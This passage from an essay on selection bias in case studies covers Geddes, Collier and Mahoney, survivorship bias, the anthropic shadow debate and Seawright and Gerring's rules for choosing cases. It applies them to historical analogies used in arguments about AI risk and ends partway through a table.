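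Collier and Mahoney (1996) raise a separate objection about scope in *Insights and Pitfalls*. They point out that Skocpol had limited the theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly set aside Mexico and Bolivia. Geddes does not dispute that boundary, so Skocpol would have expected the different pattern found in Latin America. But if we accept the boundary, the Bolivian revolution is no longer evidence for the theory either, and very few countries remain to test it on.

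### Where the record stops

Choosing when a case ends can have the same effect as choosing the case by its outcome. Geddes's third example is a study of Chilean inflation by the economist Albert Hirschman. Prices rose by 84 per cent in 1955, but by only 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961, the last year in Hirschman's figures. Hirschman suggested that inflation had let rival groups fight over the national income without violence, each winning "sham victories", and that after a few rounds they would see that the fight was futile.

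Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that inflation had returned. The two years of low inflation now looked like the work of one conservative president, Jorge Alessandri, who had won the 1958 election with 31 per cent of the vote and then pushed through a stabilisation programme. This alternative explanation was already obvious in 1961, so even then a cautious observer had reason not to base a theory of political learning on two low figures.

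Hirschman may have been that cautious observer. Collier and Mahoney found that Geddes's quotation from him leaves out a sentence in which he allows for the opposite reading, that the groups learn nothing and "nothing is resolved". They add that a badly timed ending is not a bias in the strict sense, since it does not push the answer in a predictable direction. A study that stopped in 1955, for example, would have been far too gloomy. This matters for any argument that extends a current trend in AI, because its author has to stop at the present.

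### How much of a relation survives

When a researcher is measuring how strongly a cause affects an outcome, selecting cases by that outcome predictably makes the effect look weaker than it is. Collier and Mahoney illustrate this with an imaginary extension of Robert Putnam's research on Italy, which tried to explain the performance of regional governments by the civic-mindedness of their citizens. Across all the governments in the imaginary data, each extra point of civic-mindedness is associated with an extra 0.77 points of performance. Among only those that score at least 120 out of 200 on performance, the figure is 0.18.

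The slope flattens because governments with less civic-minded citizens reach the top group only if some other factor, such as a rich economy, has raised their performance well above what their citizens' civic-mindedness would predict. Governments with very civic-minded citizens can get there without much help from other factors. Many governments in the top group have therefore been helped by other factors, which makes civic-mindedness seem to matter less than it does. Choosing cases by the *cause* does not flatten the slope, at least where the relation is a straight line, because governments with a given level of civic-mindedness can still have any level of performance.

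If cause and outcome are jointly normal (roughly, if both follow bell curves and the relation between them is a straight line), a formula gives the size of the loss. Call the true slope b and the correlation between cause and outcome ρ. Let k be the share of the outcome's variance, a measure of its spread, that remains after selection. Then:

slope in the selected cases = b × k ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − k))

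The formula takes three steps to derive:

1. Selecting on Y reduces its variance to k times what it was.
2. The average value of X at each level of Y stays the same, so the covariance of X and Y also falls to k times its old value.
3. A share ρ² of the variance of X goes along with Y, and this part shrinks by the factor k. The other part, 1 − ρ², is unaffected. The new variance of X is therefore the old one times (1 − ρ² + ρ²k), which equals 1 − ρ²(1 − k).

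A slope is the covariance divided by the variance of X, and dividing the second result by the third gives the formula.

To use it we need k, which we can work out from the variance of a bell curve with one side cut off, given in the chapter *Limited Dependent Variables* in William Greene's econometrics textbook. Keeping only the top half of outcomes makes k about 0.36. With a correlation of 0.6, the slope is then 0.36 ÷ (1 − 0.6² × 0.64), or about 47 per cent of its true value. The next table gives the share of the slope that remains in other cases.

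| Outcomes kept | k | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.36 | 39% | 47% | 75% |
| Top quarter | 0.24 | 26% | 33% | 63% |
| Top tenth | 0.17 | 18% | 24% | 52% |

The loss is worst for causes only loosely related to the outcome, as most causes in history are. The figures are the same for the bottom half, quarter or tenth, so someone who studies only disasters underrates a cause as badly as someone who studies only successes.

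Selection by outcome can mislead even without a sharp cut-off. Bishop (1977), in *Estimation When the Sampling Ratio Is a Linear Function of the Dependent*, derived a formula of the same form for surveys in which successful people are only somewhat more or less likely to appear. In the paper's real example, on the effect of schooling on earnings, each extra year of school went with roughly 9 per cent higher yearly earnings for white American men in a national sample. The figure was between 6 and 7 per cent in a sample from low-income neighbourhoods, where people often live because they earn little.

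Greene's chapter cites a result by Chung and Goldberger that when an outcome has several causes, all the slopes shrink in the same proportion, as long as the average of each cause changes in a straight line with the outcome. A biased sample then still ranks the causes in the right order.

Researchers can sometimes correct for the selection. Greene uses a 1987 newspaper report on households with incomes of at least $100,000, which had an average income of $142,000 and made up only 2 per cent of American households. Assuming a standard shape for the income distribution, Greene estimates an average of $25,554 for all households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. But this method requires a known cut-off, a known share above it and a plausible shape for the whole distribution, and historians of technology rarely know what share of all risky inventions the famous ones make up.

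### Two opposite errors

Choosing cases by their outcome can therefore make a real cause look weak, but it can also make an irrelevant trait look like a cause. The first error comes from comparing the selected cases with one another, and the second from listing what they share. Collier and Mahoney reserve "selection bias" for the first and call the second a problem of no variance, because the outcome is the same in every case. The same problem arises if the cause is the same in every case. Someone who tries to learn what revolutions lead to by studying only countries that had one may mistake anything those countries later had in common for a consequence.

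The distinction raises a difficulty for Geddes's first test. If selection bias were at work, repression and growth should be less closely related among the fast-growing East Asian countries than across the developing world, but they were much more closely related. Collier and Mahoney suspect that repression works differently in different settings. They also question the comparison with more advanced countries, which seems to leave out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, three of the seven East Asian cases. It includes Chile and Argentina as repressive countries that grew slowly, but in both a powerful labour movement had contributed to a crisis, which may have caused both the repression and the slow growth. Collier and Mahoney think that correcting for these problems would reveal a substantial positive relation between repression and growth among the advanced countries. They call their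 conclusion tentative, and they did not redo the analysis. Geddes's general point still holds, because nobody could have learned how repression and growth are related from the five admired countries alone.

People who study a few cases in depth are also prone to generalizing too far from extreme outcomes. Such outcomes usually need an unusual combination of causes, and a careful researcher will often find it. The explanation may be right for those cases and still tell us little about ordinary ones. Collier and Mahoney see signs of this in Michael Porter's *The Competitive Advantage of Nations*, which studied ten important trading nations that were already competitive or rapidly becoming so. Porter included industries that had failed, so the outcome varied, but only within successful countries. Anything that makes a whole economy competitive was likely to be present in all ten and therefore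 hard to notice. Porter concluded that each nation faces unique issues, but this choice of countries would tend to suggest that even if it were false.

The bias remains even if a researcher is interested only in the ten nations and intends no wider claim. In the illustration based on Putnam, one government is near the bottom of the high performers and another is near the top. Someone who compares only high performers will attribute most of the gap between them to miscellaneous other factors, but the full set of governments shows that civic-mindedness accounts for nearly all of it. Studying each case more closely does not solve the problem, since it adds detail about the same unusual governments.

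Widening the comparison can cause problems, however, if different causes are at work in the added cases. Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied crises in which American attempts to deter an opponent had failed, and wanted to explain why the failures took different forms. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that George and Smoke's book includes hardly any successes. Collier and Mahoney think the narrow choice was reasonable for George and Smoke's own question, because the causes at work in a crisis may not be the ones that keep the peace in ordinary times. They object only where George and Smoke treat the failures as a test of deterrence theory in general. Even if the theory is right most of the time, complications should be expected in the cases where deterrence failed.

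### What these studies are still good for

In a 1994 book, the methodologists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba advised avoiding studies in which every case has the same outcome, because "nothing whatsoever can be learned" from them about the outcome's causes. Collier and Mahoney find this too strong, and note that later in the book, King, Keohane and Verba accept such studies as a possible first step.

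Cases chosen by their outcome can still be useful for discovery. Geddes agrees that closely studying a few successes or disasters is an excellent way to learn how something came about and to find causes worth testing. When little is known about an outcome, one or two thorough studies may be more useful than a broad comparison by someone who does not yet know what to measure. Researchers can also ask what would have happened in the same case without the suspected cause. They then use an imagined case in place of the missing negative one, so their conclusion is only as strong as their reasons for imagining it that way.

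Cases that share an outcome can also rule out a *necessary condition*, something without which the outcome cannot happen. If somebody claims that revolutions require a foreign threat, a single revolution without one refutes the claim. Geddes's test counted only lost wars as threats, and Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without losing a war. Geddes admits that these cases do not refute the claim, because both countries may have been under lesser pressure that Skocpol would count as a threat.

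When every chosen case has the condition, we also need to know how common the condition is in the rest of the population. If 90 per cent of all countries have some trait, five countries picked at random will all have it 59 per cent of the time, so finding it in five revolutions is not surprising. If only 20 per cent have it, all five would have it by chance only about three times in 10,000. The trait could then hardly be irrelevant, though it might still be a by-product of the real cause.

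### Bias inside the historical sources

Even a well-chosen set of cases can mislead if its author takes the facts from histories that suit the argument. Few people who compare historical cases work in the archives, so they rely on historians, who disagree with one another. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, warns that social scientists tend to prefer accounts that fit the theory they are testing. This biases the test in the theory's favor, even if the researcher doesn't intend it.

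Møller and Skaaning (2024), in *Getting the Context Right in Quantitative Historical Analysis*, describe what they see as a recent example. Bruce and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita had argued that agreements between popes and kings in 1107 and 1122 gave kings new power over the appointment of bishops, and with it a reason to encourage economic growth. According to Møller and Skaaning, most medieval historians believe nearly the opposite, that the agreements reduced the control kings and emperors had held over these appointments for centuries. Emperors had even appointed twelve of the twenty-five popes between 955 and 1057. The Bueno de Mesquitas claim only that kings gained in wealthier dioceses relative to poorer ones, but Møller and Skaaning reply that royal control fell sharply in the wealthy dioceses too.

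Some of the trouble came from the choice of sources. The article relies on several very old works, one of them from 1855. It also quotes a 1973 book on the English king Henry II to show that kings interfered in appointments, but the quotation ends before the monks of Canterbury, the most important diocese, ignore the candidate the king suggested.

Møller and Skaaning describe another problem, "reading history backward", which means projecting modern ideas onto a time that did not have them. The Bueno de Mesquitas treat the agreements as if they were modern treaties, in force everywhere from the first day. But news travelled so badly that Anselm, one of the most famous churchmen in Europe, had not heard of the pope's 1075 ban on royal appointments when he became archbishop of Canterbury in 1093. The article also sorts bishops into the king's men and the pope's men by searching online biographies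 for words such as "monk" and "lawyer". These words do not reliably show which side a bishop was on, because medieval administrators were all clergy, and a clergyman who wanted a good post in the Church often studied law. Collecting more data in this way would repeat the mistake.

Lustick recommends studying how historians disagree before relying on any of them. An author can apply this by stating whose account a case follows, who disputes it, and whether a different account would change the conclusion. Historians have argued for generations about how soon English workers gained from the Industrial Revolution, so a forecast about AI and wages that rests on that episode may depend on which historians its author happened to read.

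## Selection in optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI

In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, listed old fears that now look foolish. Socrates worried that writing would weaken people's memories. The Catholic Church worried that it would lose control of doctrine because of printing, and other people thought that train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. LeCun also mentioned a website that collects old newspaper clippings with mistaken predictions about technology. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument that month in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using fire and the myth of Prometheus as the example.

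People who expect AI to go badly have their own lists of species and peoples that stronger rivals displaced, and of companies that hid the harm they did. Geddes's objection to studying only the countries that grew fast applies to all these lists. A reader can test any of them by asking how the author found the cases, which cases are missing, and whether those would make AI look safer or more dangerous.

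### Lists of false alarms

A technology gets onto a list like LeCun's because the fears about it proved wrong. This excludes airships, asbestos and thalidomide, and adding them would make AI look more dangerous. Statisticians call this kind of selection on the outcome *survivorship bias*. LeCun's argument depends on the premise that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies. His list supports only the claim that people overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out safe, and we could apply that claim to AI only if we already knew AI was safe.

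A defender can reply that many of these technologies were dangerous at first. Engines caught fire, and engineers learned to add firewalls and extinguishers. This is a better argument, but it no longer depends on the list. It depends on a claim about mechanism, that people make technologies safe by trial and error. The dispute is then whether people would notice the worst errors with AI in time and survive them.

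Selection also occurs within each case, because a new technology attracts many warnings and the list includes only the silliest. Nobody suffocated from the speed of a train, but people who feared crashes were right. In 1842 a derailment and fire near Versailles killed at least fifty people. Some of the listed fears also came true. The Church lost control of doctrine after printing arrived, because printers spread Martin Luther's writings across Europe within a few years.

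Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to the argument, made in a thread, that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee was fine. People had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

Alexander tried to find an interpretation that makes the argument work. It could be meant to show that people are sometimes wrong to worry, but this refutes only someone who is completely certain that AI is dangerous. It could also be meant to remind readers of all the other panics. But readers also know of dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, so the reminder supports the argument only if panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander doubts that anyone has established which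 is more common, and thinks it may be impossible to establish.

Alexander found the same fault in pessimistic arguments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is meant to make readers less sure that superintelligence is impossible. But people have also correctly called perpetual motion impossible.

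### What three hand-picked cases are worth

How much an example should change our minds depends on how the person offering it found it. Alexander imagines someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If that person was looking for pro-Russian facts, we should change our minds by "almost zero", because one side is bound to be better at something. If the person came across the tanks by chance, they count for slightly more.

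Suppose one person thinks 30 per cent of new technologies cause a disaster and another thinks 10 per cent do. We draw three technologies at random, and all three caused one. The chance of this is 0.3³ = 0.027 if the first person is right and 0.1³ = 0.001 if the second is, so the result is 27 times as likely under the higher figure. A reader who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now be about 96 per cent confident in the higher one.

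Now suppose that an advocate searches 30 technologies and shows us three disasters. The advocate can do this whenever the 30 contain at least three, which has the probability:

P(at least 3) = 1 − P(none) − P(exactly 1) − P(exactly 2)

This probability is 0.998 if the true rate is 30 per cent and 0.589 if it is 10 per cent. The ratio is only about 1.7 to 1, so the undecided reader should move from 50 to about 63 per cent confidence that the rate is 30 per cent.

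| What the advocate did | Probability if the rate is 30% | Probability if the rate is 10% | Which rate the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew three at random, and all were disasters | 0.027 | 0.001 | 30%, by 27 to 1 |
| Searched 30 and showed three disasters | 0.998 | 0.589 | 30%, by 1.7 to 1 |
| Searched 100 and showed three disasters | 1.000 | 0.998 | Neither |
| Searched 30 and reported that exactly three were disasters | 0.007 | 0.236 | 10%, by 33 to 1 |

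In the last row, the advocate presents the same three disasters as in the second row but also reports the other 27 technologies, and the evidence strongly favours the opponent. The calculation is the same for an optimist who presents three false alarms. A long list of cases would be strong evidence if its author had looked at few others, but authors rarely report how many cases they looked at.

### Displaced species and peoples

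In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. Other writers add the Neanderthals, the dodo, or peoples whom European empires conquered. They most often cite the conquistadors in Mexico.

Such lists leave out the weaker parties that did well. Rats, crows and wheat have all spread with humans. Japan and Siam kept their independence from the European empires, and Ethiopia kept it by defeating an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Including these cases would make AI look less dangerous, at least if the outcome that matters is survival. If the outcome is losing control, dogs and chickens support the pessimist's case, because they are numerous but humans decide how they live. An author has to choose between the two outcomes before counting cases.

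Extinction by itself is also weak evidence about the effects of stronger rivals. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that over 99 per cent of species that ever existed are extinct, and that species died out regularly long before humans existed. Gradual changes in the environment caused many of these extinctions, and asteroids and volcanoes caused others.

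The length of the list is also misleading. Gorillas, dodos and hundreds of other species all encountered the same much more intelligent species, humans. Together, these cases provide many observations of what humans do, but close to a single observation of what a much more intelligent species does.

### Companies that hid harms

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses history more carefully. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on governing AI, and the report bases part of its advice on the cases of tobacco, oil and the early internet.

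Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. In 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "Doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Lawsuits eventually made the evidence public, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated 200 to 240 billion dollars over its first 25 years.

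The oil industry's case is similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide could melt the ice caps, and ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming quite accurately, while the industry told the public that the science was uncertain. Fixes to the internet's security were also delayed, but without deceit. Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's experimental program got out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, but the underlying weaknesses remained.

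Bommasani and colleagues say they concentrated on "critical junctures", moments when regulation could have changed the result. Like Mahoney and Goertz's rule about possible outcomes, this excludes cases that regulation could not have changed. But it also means that earlier action would have helped in every main case, so these cases can't test whether early action usually helps. For balance, Bommasani and colleagues added three brief cases in which regulation worked. The six cases cover only two of the four possible combinations of cause and outcome.

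| | Harm mostly contained | Harm spread or persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Firm rules | Pesticides, building codes, seat belts | |
| Weak, late or no rules | | Tobacco, oil, internet security |

Cases for the empty boxes are easy to find. Citigroup, which had resident examiners, belongs in the upper box. Personal computers, which spread with few safety rules and did little harm, belong in the lower one. Leaving such cases out may make regulation look more effective than it is. Some readers of the draft similarly complained that the cases mostly described policy successes and left out failures.

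If the claim is only about concealment, two exposed industries can't show how common it is, because the omitted cases could bias the estimate in either direction. A company that published bad news about its own product early may have caused no scandal and left little for historians to study. The public learned what the tobacco companies knew because courts forced them to release documents, and other companies' secrets may never have come to light.

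The two cases do support a mechanism claim, because the internal documents record the steps. A company learns of a danger before anyone else, it would lose money by admitting it, and outsiders cannot check. Bommasani and colleagues claim little more than this. They say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives, and they mention that many have published safety frameworks. Several critics of the draft thought this openness made tobacco and oil a poor comparison. But the tobacco companies also paid for research and talked about it in public, so this kind of openness does not rule the mechanism out unless outsiders can verify what a company publishes. Bommasani and colleagues recommend making such verification possible.

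### Starting from the warnings

A better list would be compiled from warnings before anyone knows which are right, but most collections are not. *Warnings*, by Clarke and Eddy, describes people who foresaw disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident but whom nobody heeded. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) thought that Clarke and Eddy had chosen their warnings well but had not managed to explain how. Without that explanation, readers cannot apply the method to an unresolved warning, such as the one about AI.

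The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair list. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Mazur examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and judged, a generation later, whether each warning had been right. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled the cases, so Mazur could not pick them to suit a conclusion. Warnings that reached the press from scientists at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or citizen campaigners.

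Lawless's list covers only warnings that became public controversies. A review of Mazur's book in the journal *Choice* pointed out that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that got no attention and later proved true. Adding these warnings would make warnings look more reliable, but many other obscure warnings must also have been wrong, so it is unclear which way the list is biased.

The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of "late lessons", by contrast, consisted mostly of true warnings that governments ignored, such as those about asbestos. The agency acknowledged the lack of false alarms and looked for some in a second volume in 2013. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for that volume and accepted only four as genuine, including the one behind the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. In most of the others, the risk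 was real, the science was still unsettled, or no government had acted.

The agency's count of four false alarms in 88 cases is weaker evidence against LeCun than it appears, because the agency counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated and the regulation later proved unnecessary. This excludes foolish fears that no government acted on, like the one about breathing on trains. The 88 cases also came from critics of precaution, so, like LeCun's cases, they are not a random sample of warnings.

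### Warnings that people acted on

It is hard to tell whether a warning was true if people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit these gases in 1987, and the worst damage never happened. In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo counts this as a true prediction of doom that cooperation averted, but someone who looks only at the result could call it a false alarm.

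A warning ends in a visible disaster only if it is true and people ignore it. Suppose that half of 100 warnings are true and that people act in time on half of the true ones. There will be 25 disasters, and an observer who counts the other 75 warnings as false alarms will conclude that 75 per cent were false, when the real figure is 50 per cent.

The opposite mistake is to credit the people who gave the warning whenever a predicted disaster doesn't happen, which would make it impossible for a warning to be wrong. We need evidence about the danger that does not depend on how things turned out. There is plenty of such evidence for ozone. Scientists measured the hole over Antarctica and traced it to the gases, and in 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA used a simulation to estimate that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been destroyed by 2065 without controls.

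The year 2000 bug is harder to classify. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong when the date changed. The repairs may have been the reason, since the fault was real. In Sheffield, programmers missed a hospital computer, which then miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, because both countries used a lot of software that American companies had already repaired. The fairest way to code the case is as a true warning with an exaggerated forecast of the damage.

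Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares AI to earlier fears of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, none of which has destroyed civilisation so far. It is again unclear how to code these cases. Fear of nuclear war may have helped leaders avoid one, higher crop yields helped prevent the famines expected from overpopulation, and global warming is still under way. The article concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the trend.

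### What a clean record can show

Even if every item on that list was a false alarm, we can ask how much comfort to take from a record without disasters. Statisticians use the *rule of three*. If the chance of disaster is p in each of n independent cases, the chance of no disaster at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

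The approximation works well from about 30 cases upwards.

| Cases without a disaster | Exact upper bound on p | 3 ÷ n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

No nuclear war has occurred in the roughly 80 years since 1945. If we treat each year as a separate case, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the risk of one is about 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of a war within the next 50 years would be about 85 per cent. The record can't rule out a risk this high, but it doesn't show that the risk is this high.

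Optimists can lower the upper bound on the risk by adding harmless inventions to the list. A thousand of them would bring it down to 0.3 per cent, but most, like the zip fastener, could never have caused a catastrophe. If only five past technologies were powerful enough to threaten civilisation, the fact that none caused a catastrophe is compatible with a 45 per cent risk from the sixth. The same rule applies to the pessimist's argument that no species has ever kept control over a more intelligent one. If humans are the only relevant example, n is 1 and the upper bound on the chance of keeping control is 95 per cent.

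### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Human extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to look back on it. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses an argument by Ryan Briggs, who notes that people have often predicted the end of the world and, as far as we know, have always been wrong. Anyone able to check that record will find that the predictions failed, however dangerous the past was. The record of smaller disasters doesn't have this problem, since people survived the Black Death and both world wars and could count the dead.

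Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes us underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented our existence. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in each period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. A period then ends in one of three ways:

- no eruption: 50 per cent
- an eruption that humanity survives: 5 per cent
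- an eruption that kills everyone: 45 per cent

Survivors can look back only on periods of the first two types, so they will find eruptions in about 5 of every 55 past periods, or one in eleven. The true rate is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, survivors would find none in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should then put no confidence in estimates based on the historical record. Tegmark and Bostrom had already argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that the long survival of life on Earth does not show that cosmic catastrophes are rare, and had looked for a way to estimate their frequency without relying on that survival.

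Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. Survivors of such a dangerous world would see few eruptions, but there would hardly ever be any survivors, so the fact that we are here is itself evidence that the world is safer. Suppose that we look back on eleven periods and find one eruption. If p is the chance of an eruption and q the chance of surviving one, the probability of this history is:

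11 × p × q × (1 − p)¹⁰

The factor q doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when we compare two values of p. The history is about 72 times as probable if p is one in eleven as if p is one half. The observed frequency is therefore a good estimate of p, just as it would be for a coin.

Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, whom no eruption on Earth could harm. The observer could have seen humanity die out but saw it survive, and can surely take that as evidence that eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts, so Thomas sees no reason for them to conclude anything different. The usual analogy for selection effects is a fishing net with holes too wide to catch small fish, so that a catch of big fish is no evidence about small ones. Thomas replies that the analogy fails because whether we would exist to observe anything depended on the risk, whereas the width of the holes normally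 doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond.

In the forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Rose (2024) was more than 80 per cent confident of coming to agree with Thomas entirely. The debate continued in the comments, where Lukas Finnveden found a small effect that survives if there are several inhabited planets and we reason as though we were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives. In Finnveden's example, an observer initially considers yearly extinction risks of 50 per cent and 10 per cent equally likely. After surviving a year, the observer should give the higher risk a probability of 38.5 per cent, compared with 35.7 per cent on the rival method. Finnveden thinks this way of reasoning is unreasonable anyway. Trammell, another commenter, attributed the difference to a separate puzzle about how many people will ever live. They agreed that a large effect would probably require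 people to compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of history, an assumption neither had seen anyone defend.

Thomas has the stronger argument, because people on both sides accept that we should use all our evidence, and our survival is part of it. The dispute also makes less practical difference than it seems to. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer from 200,000 years of human survival that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. They also consider the possibility that our ancestors needed a long time to become capable of science, so that only lineages lucky enough to survive that long could estimate the risk. In their simplest model, this raises the upper bound by less than a factor of two, however slow the process was, because in a very dangerous world most lineages that survived to do science would have developed it early and so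 would have a short history. The record becomes uninformative only if the process takes a fixed time almost as long as our whole past, which they find implausible.

Humanity's survival over the past 200,000 years doesn't show that AI is safe, because advanced AI didn't exist during that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their upper bound on extinction risk to natural dangers and say they can offer no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological war.

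## Typical cases and the other rules for choosing

Pakistan built nuclear weapons after its rival India had tested one, whereas Japan has never built them, despite having nuclear-armed neighbours. Someone who thinks that an armed rival drives a state to build the bomb can study Pakistan, which fits the claim, to learn how a rival's test leads to a weapons programme. Studying Japan, which contradicts the claim, may instead reveal something that the claim leaves out.

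In Seawright and Gerring's terms, Pakistan is a *typical case* and Japan is a *deviant case*. Their guide describes seven kinds of case, each with a rule for finding it in a population.

| Rule | What to choose | What it is for | How representative it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | A case that fits the general relation between cause and outcome | Checking the mechanism behind the relation | Representative, if the relation is right |
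| Diverse | Two or more cases that cover the full range of the cause, the outcome or both | Finding explanations or testing them | Covers the range, but may distort the proportions |
| Extreme | A case with a very unusual cause or outcome | Open-ended search for causes or effects | Only when compared with the background cases |
| Deviant | A case that the general relation predicts badly | Finding a new explanation, or refuting a claim that allows no exceptions | Unrepresentative until a new explanation accounts for it |
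| Influential | A case that strongly affects the estimate of the general relation | Checking that the relation does not depend on an error or an oddity | Usually unrepresentative, which does not matter here |
| Most similar | Two or more cases with the same background but a different cause | Finding a cause or testing one | Depends on whether the cases resemble the population |
| Most different | Two or more cases with the same cause and outcome but different backgrounds | Ruling out necessary conditions; weak evidence for a cause | Depends on whether the cases resemble the population |

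Seawright and Gerring apply the rules to a single dataset of countries' wealth in 1995 and their democracy scores, which range from −10 to 10. Richer countries tend to be more democratic. Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which both scored −10, are the extreme cases. Nepal is the most influential case. Benin and Costa Rica are a most similar pair, because a rough model based on legal history and distance from the equator predicts about the same wealth for both, yet Costa Rica was almost five times as rich. India and Singapore are another such pair. Singapore is also one of the eight most deviant countries, because it was rich but not very democratic. A country therefore has no fixed type, and an author who calls a case typical or deviant has to say which relation it fits or departs from.

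The rules also require a population of cases. Stephen Moore's bank tellers may be typical of workers whose jobs machines partly took over, but we can't show this without employment figures for a good number of such jobs.

### Why not choose at random?

In the computer experiment described earlier, the averages of five-case samples had a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.009 for samples of 1,000 cases. Both numbers follow from a standard formula:

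standard deviation of the sample average = σ ÷ √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population and n is the number of cases. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ is about 0.289, and the formula gives an error of 0.009 for 1,000 cases, 0.129 for five and 0.204 for two. Halving the error takes four times as many cases, so someone who had planned to study five countries would need to study twenty, and few people can study that many closely.

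A small random sample can also fail to provide any comparison. Suppose 20 per cent of a population has the cause. Two cases drawn at random will both have it or both lack it 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Even five cases will all have it or all lack it about a third of the time.

Random selection is still useful for breaking ties. Seawright and Gerring suggest sorting the population into categories, deciding how many cases to take from each, and drawing at random within a category if its members are equally suitable. In a dispute about AI, this would also make it harder for an author to pick the suitable case whose outcome best supports their argument.

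### What a typical case can show

Finding a typical case takes a prediction for every case in the population. For the data on democracy, Seawright and Gerring use this equation, in which W is the natural logarithm of a country's income per person:

predicted score = 10.52 − 4.59 × W + 0.45 × W²

The *residual* is the actual score minus the predicted one, and a typical case has a residual close to zero. Singapore's income was $27,020 per person, so W is 10.2 and the predicted score is about 10.5, which is just above the top of the scale because the equation doesn't cap its predictions. Singapore's actual score was −2, so its residual is about −12.5. Twenty-six countries scored within one point of their predictions, and any of them could serve as the typical case.

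The general relation already accounts for such a country, so researchers study it to learn how the cause produced the outcome. Seawright and Gerring describe three possible results. The researcher may find the expected steps, a different way that the cause worked, or no plausible route from cause to outcome. In the third case, the claim that one causes the other becomes doubtful, because no route was found even in a country that fits the relation well.

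A typical case is much weaker evidence about the size of an effect. We cannot observe how democratic the country would have been if it had stayed poor, and its closeness to the line is not evidence for the line, because we chose it for being close. A country with a small residual may also still be unusual if the equation leaves out an important cause.

Even if the equation is correct, the cause may not have had its usual effect in a particular country. Hertog (2021), in *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*, explains this by dividing the residual into two parts. One part arises because the cause has a stronger effect in some cases than in others, and the other comes from unrelated influences on the outcome. For example, more schooling may raise economic growth on average but do little in a country with no jobs for graduates. If good weather happens to raise growth there by the missing amount,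 the country will be exactly on the line. A researcher who visits it to see how schooling promotes growth will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that schooling never does.

Hertog therefore recommends a different choice for testing a mechanism that somebody has already proposed. The researcher should pick a case in which the outcome was even *stronger* than predicted, since the cause is more likely to have worked there. If both parts of the residual follow bell curves and are independent, the effect to expect in a given case is:

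expected effect = average effect + residual × v ÷ (v + w)

Here v is the variance of the effect across cases, and w is the variance due to everything else. Suppose schooling adds one percentage point to yearly growth on average, v is 1, and w is 3.

| Country chosen | Expected effect of schooling | Chance that schooling had no effect or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 point | 16% |
| Exactly on the line | 1 point | 12% |
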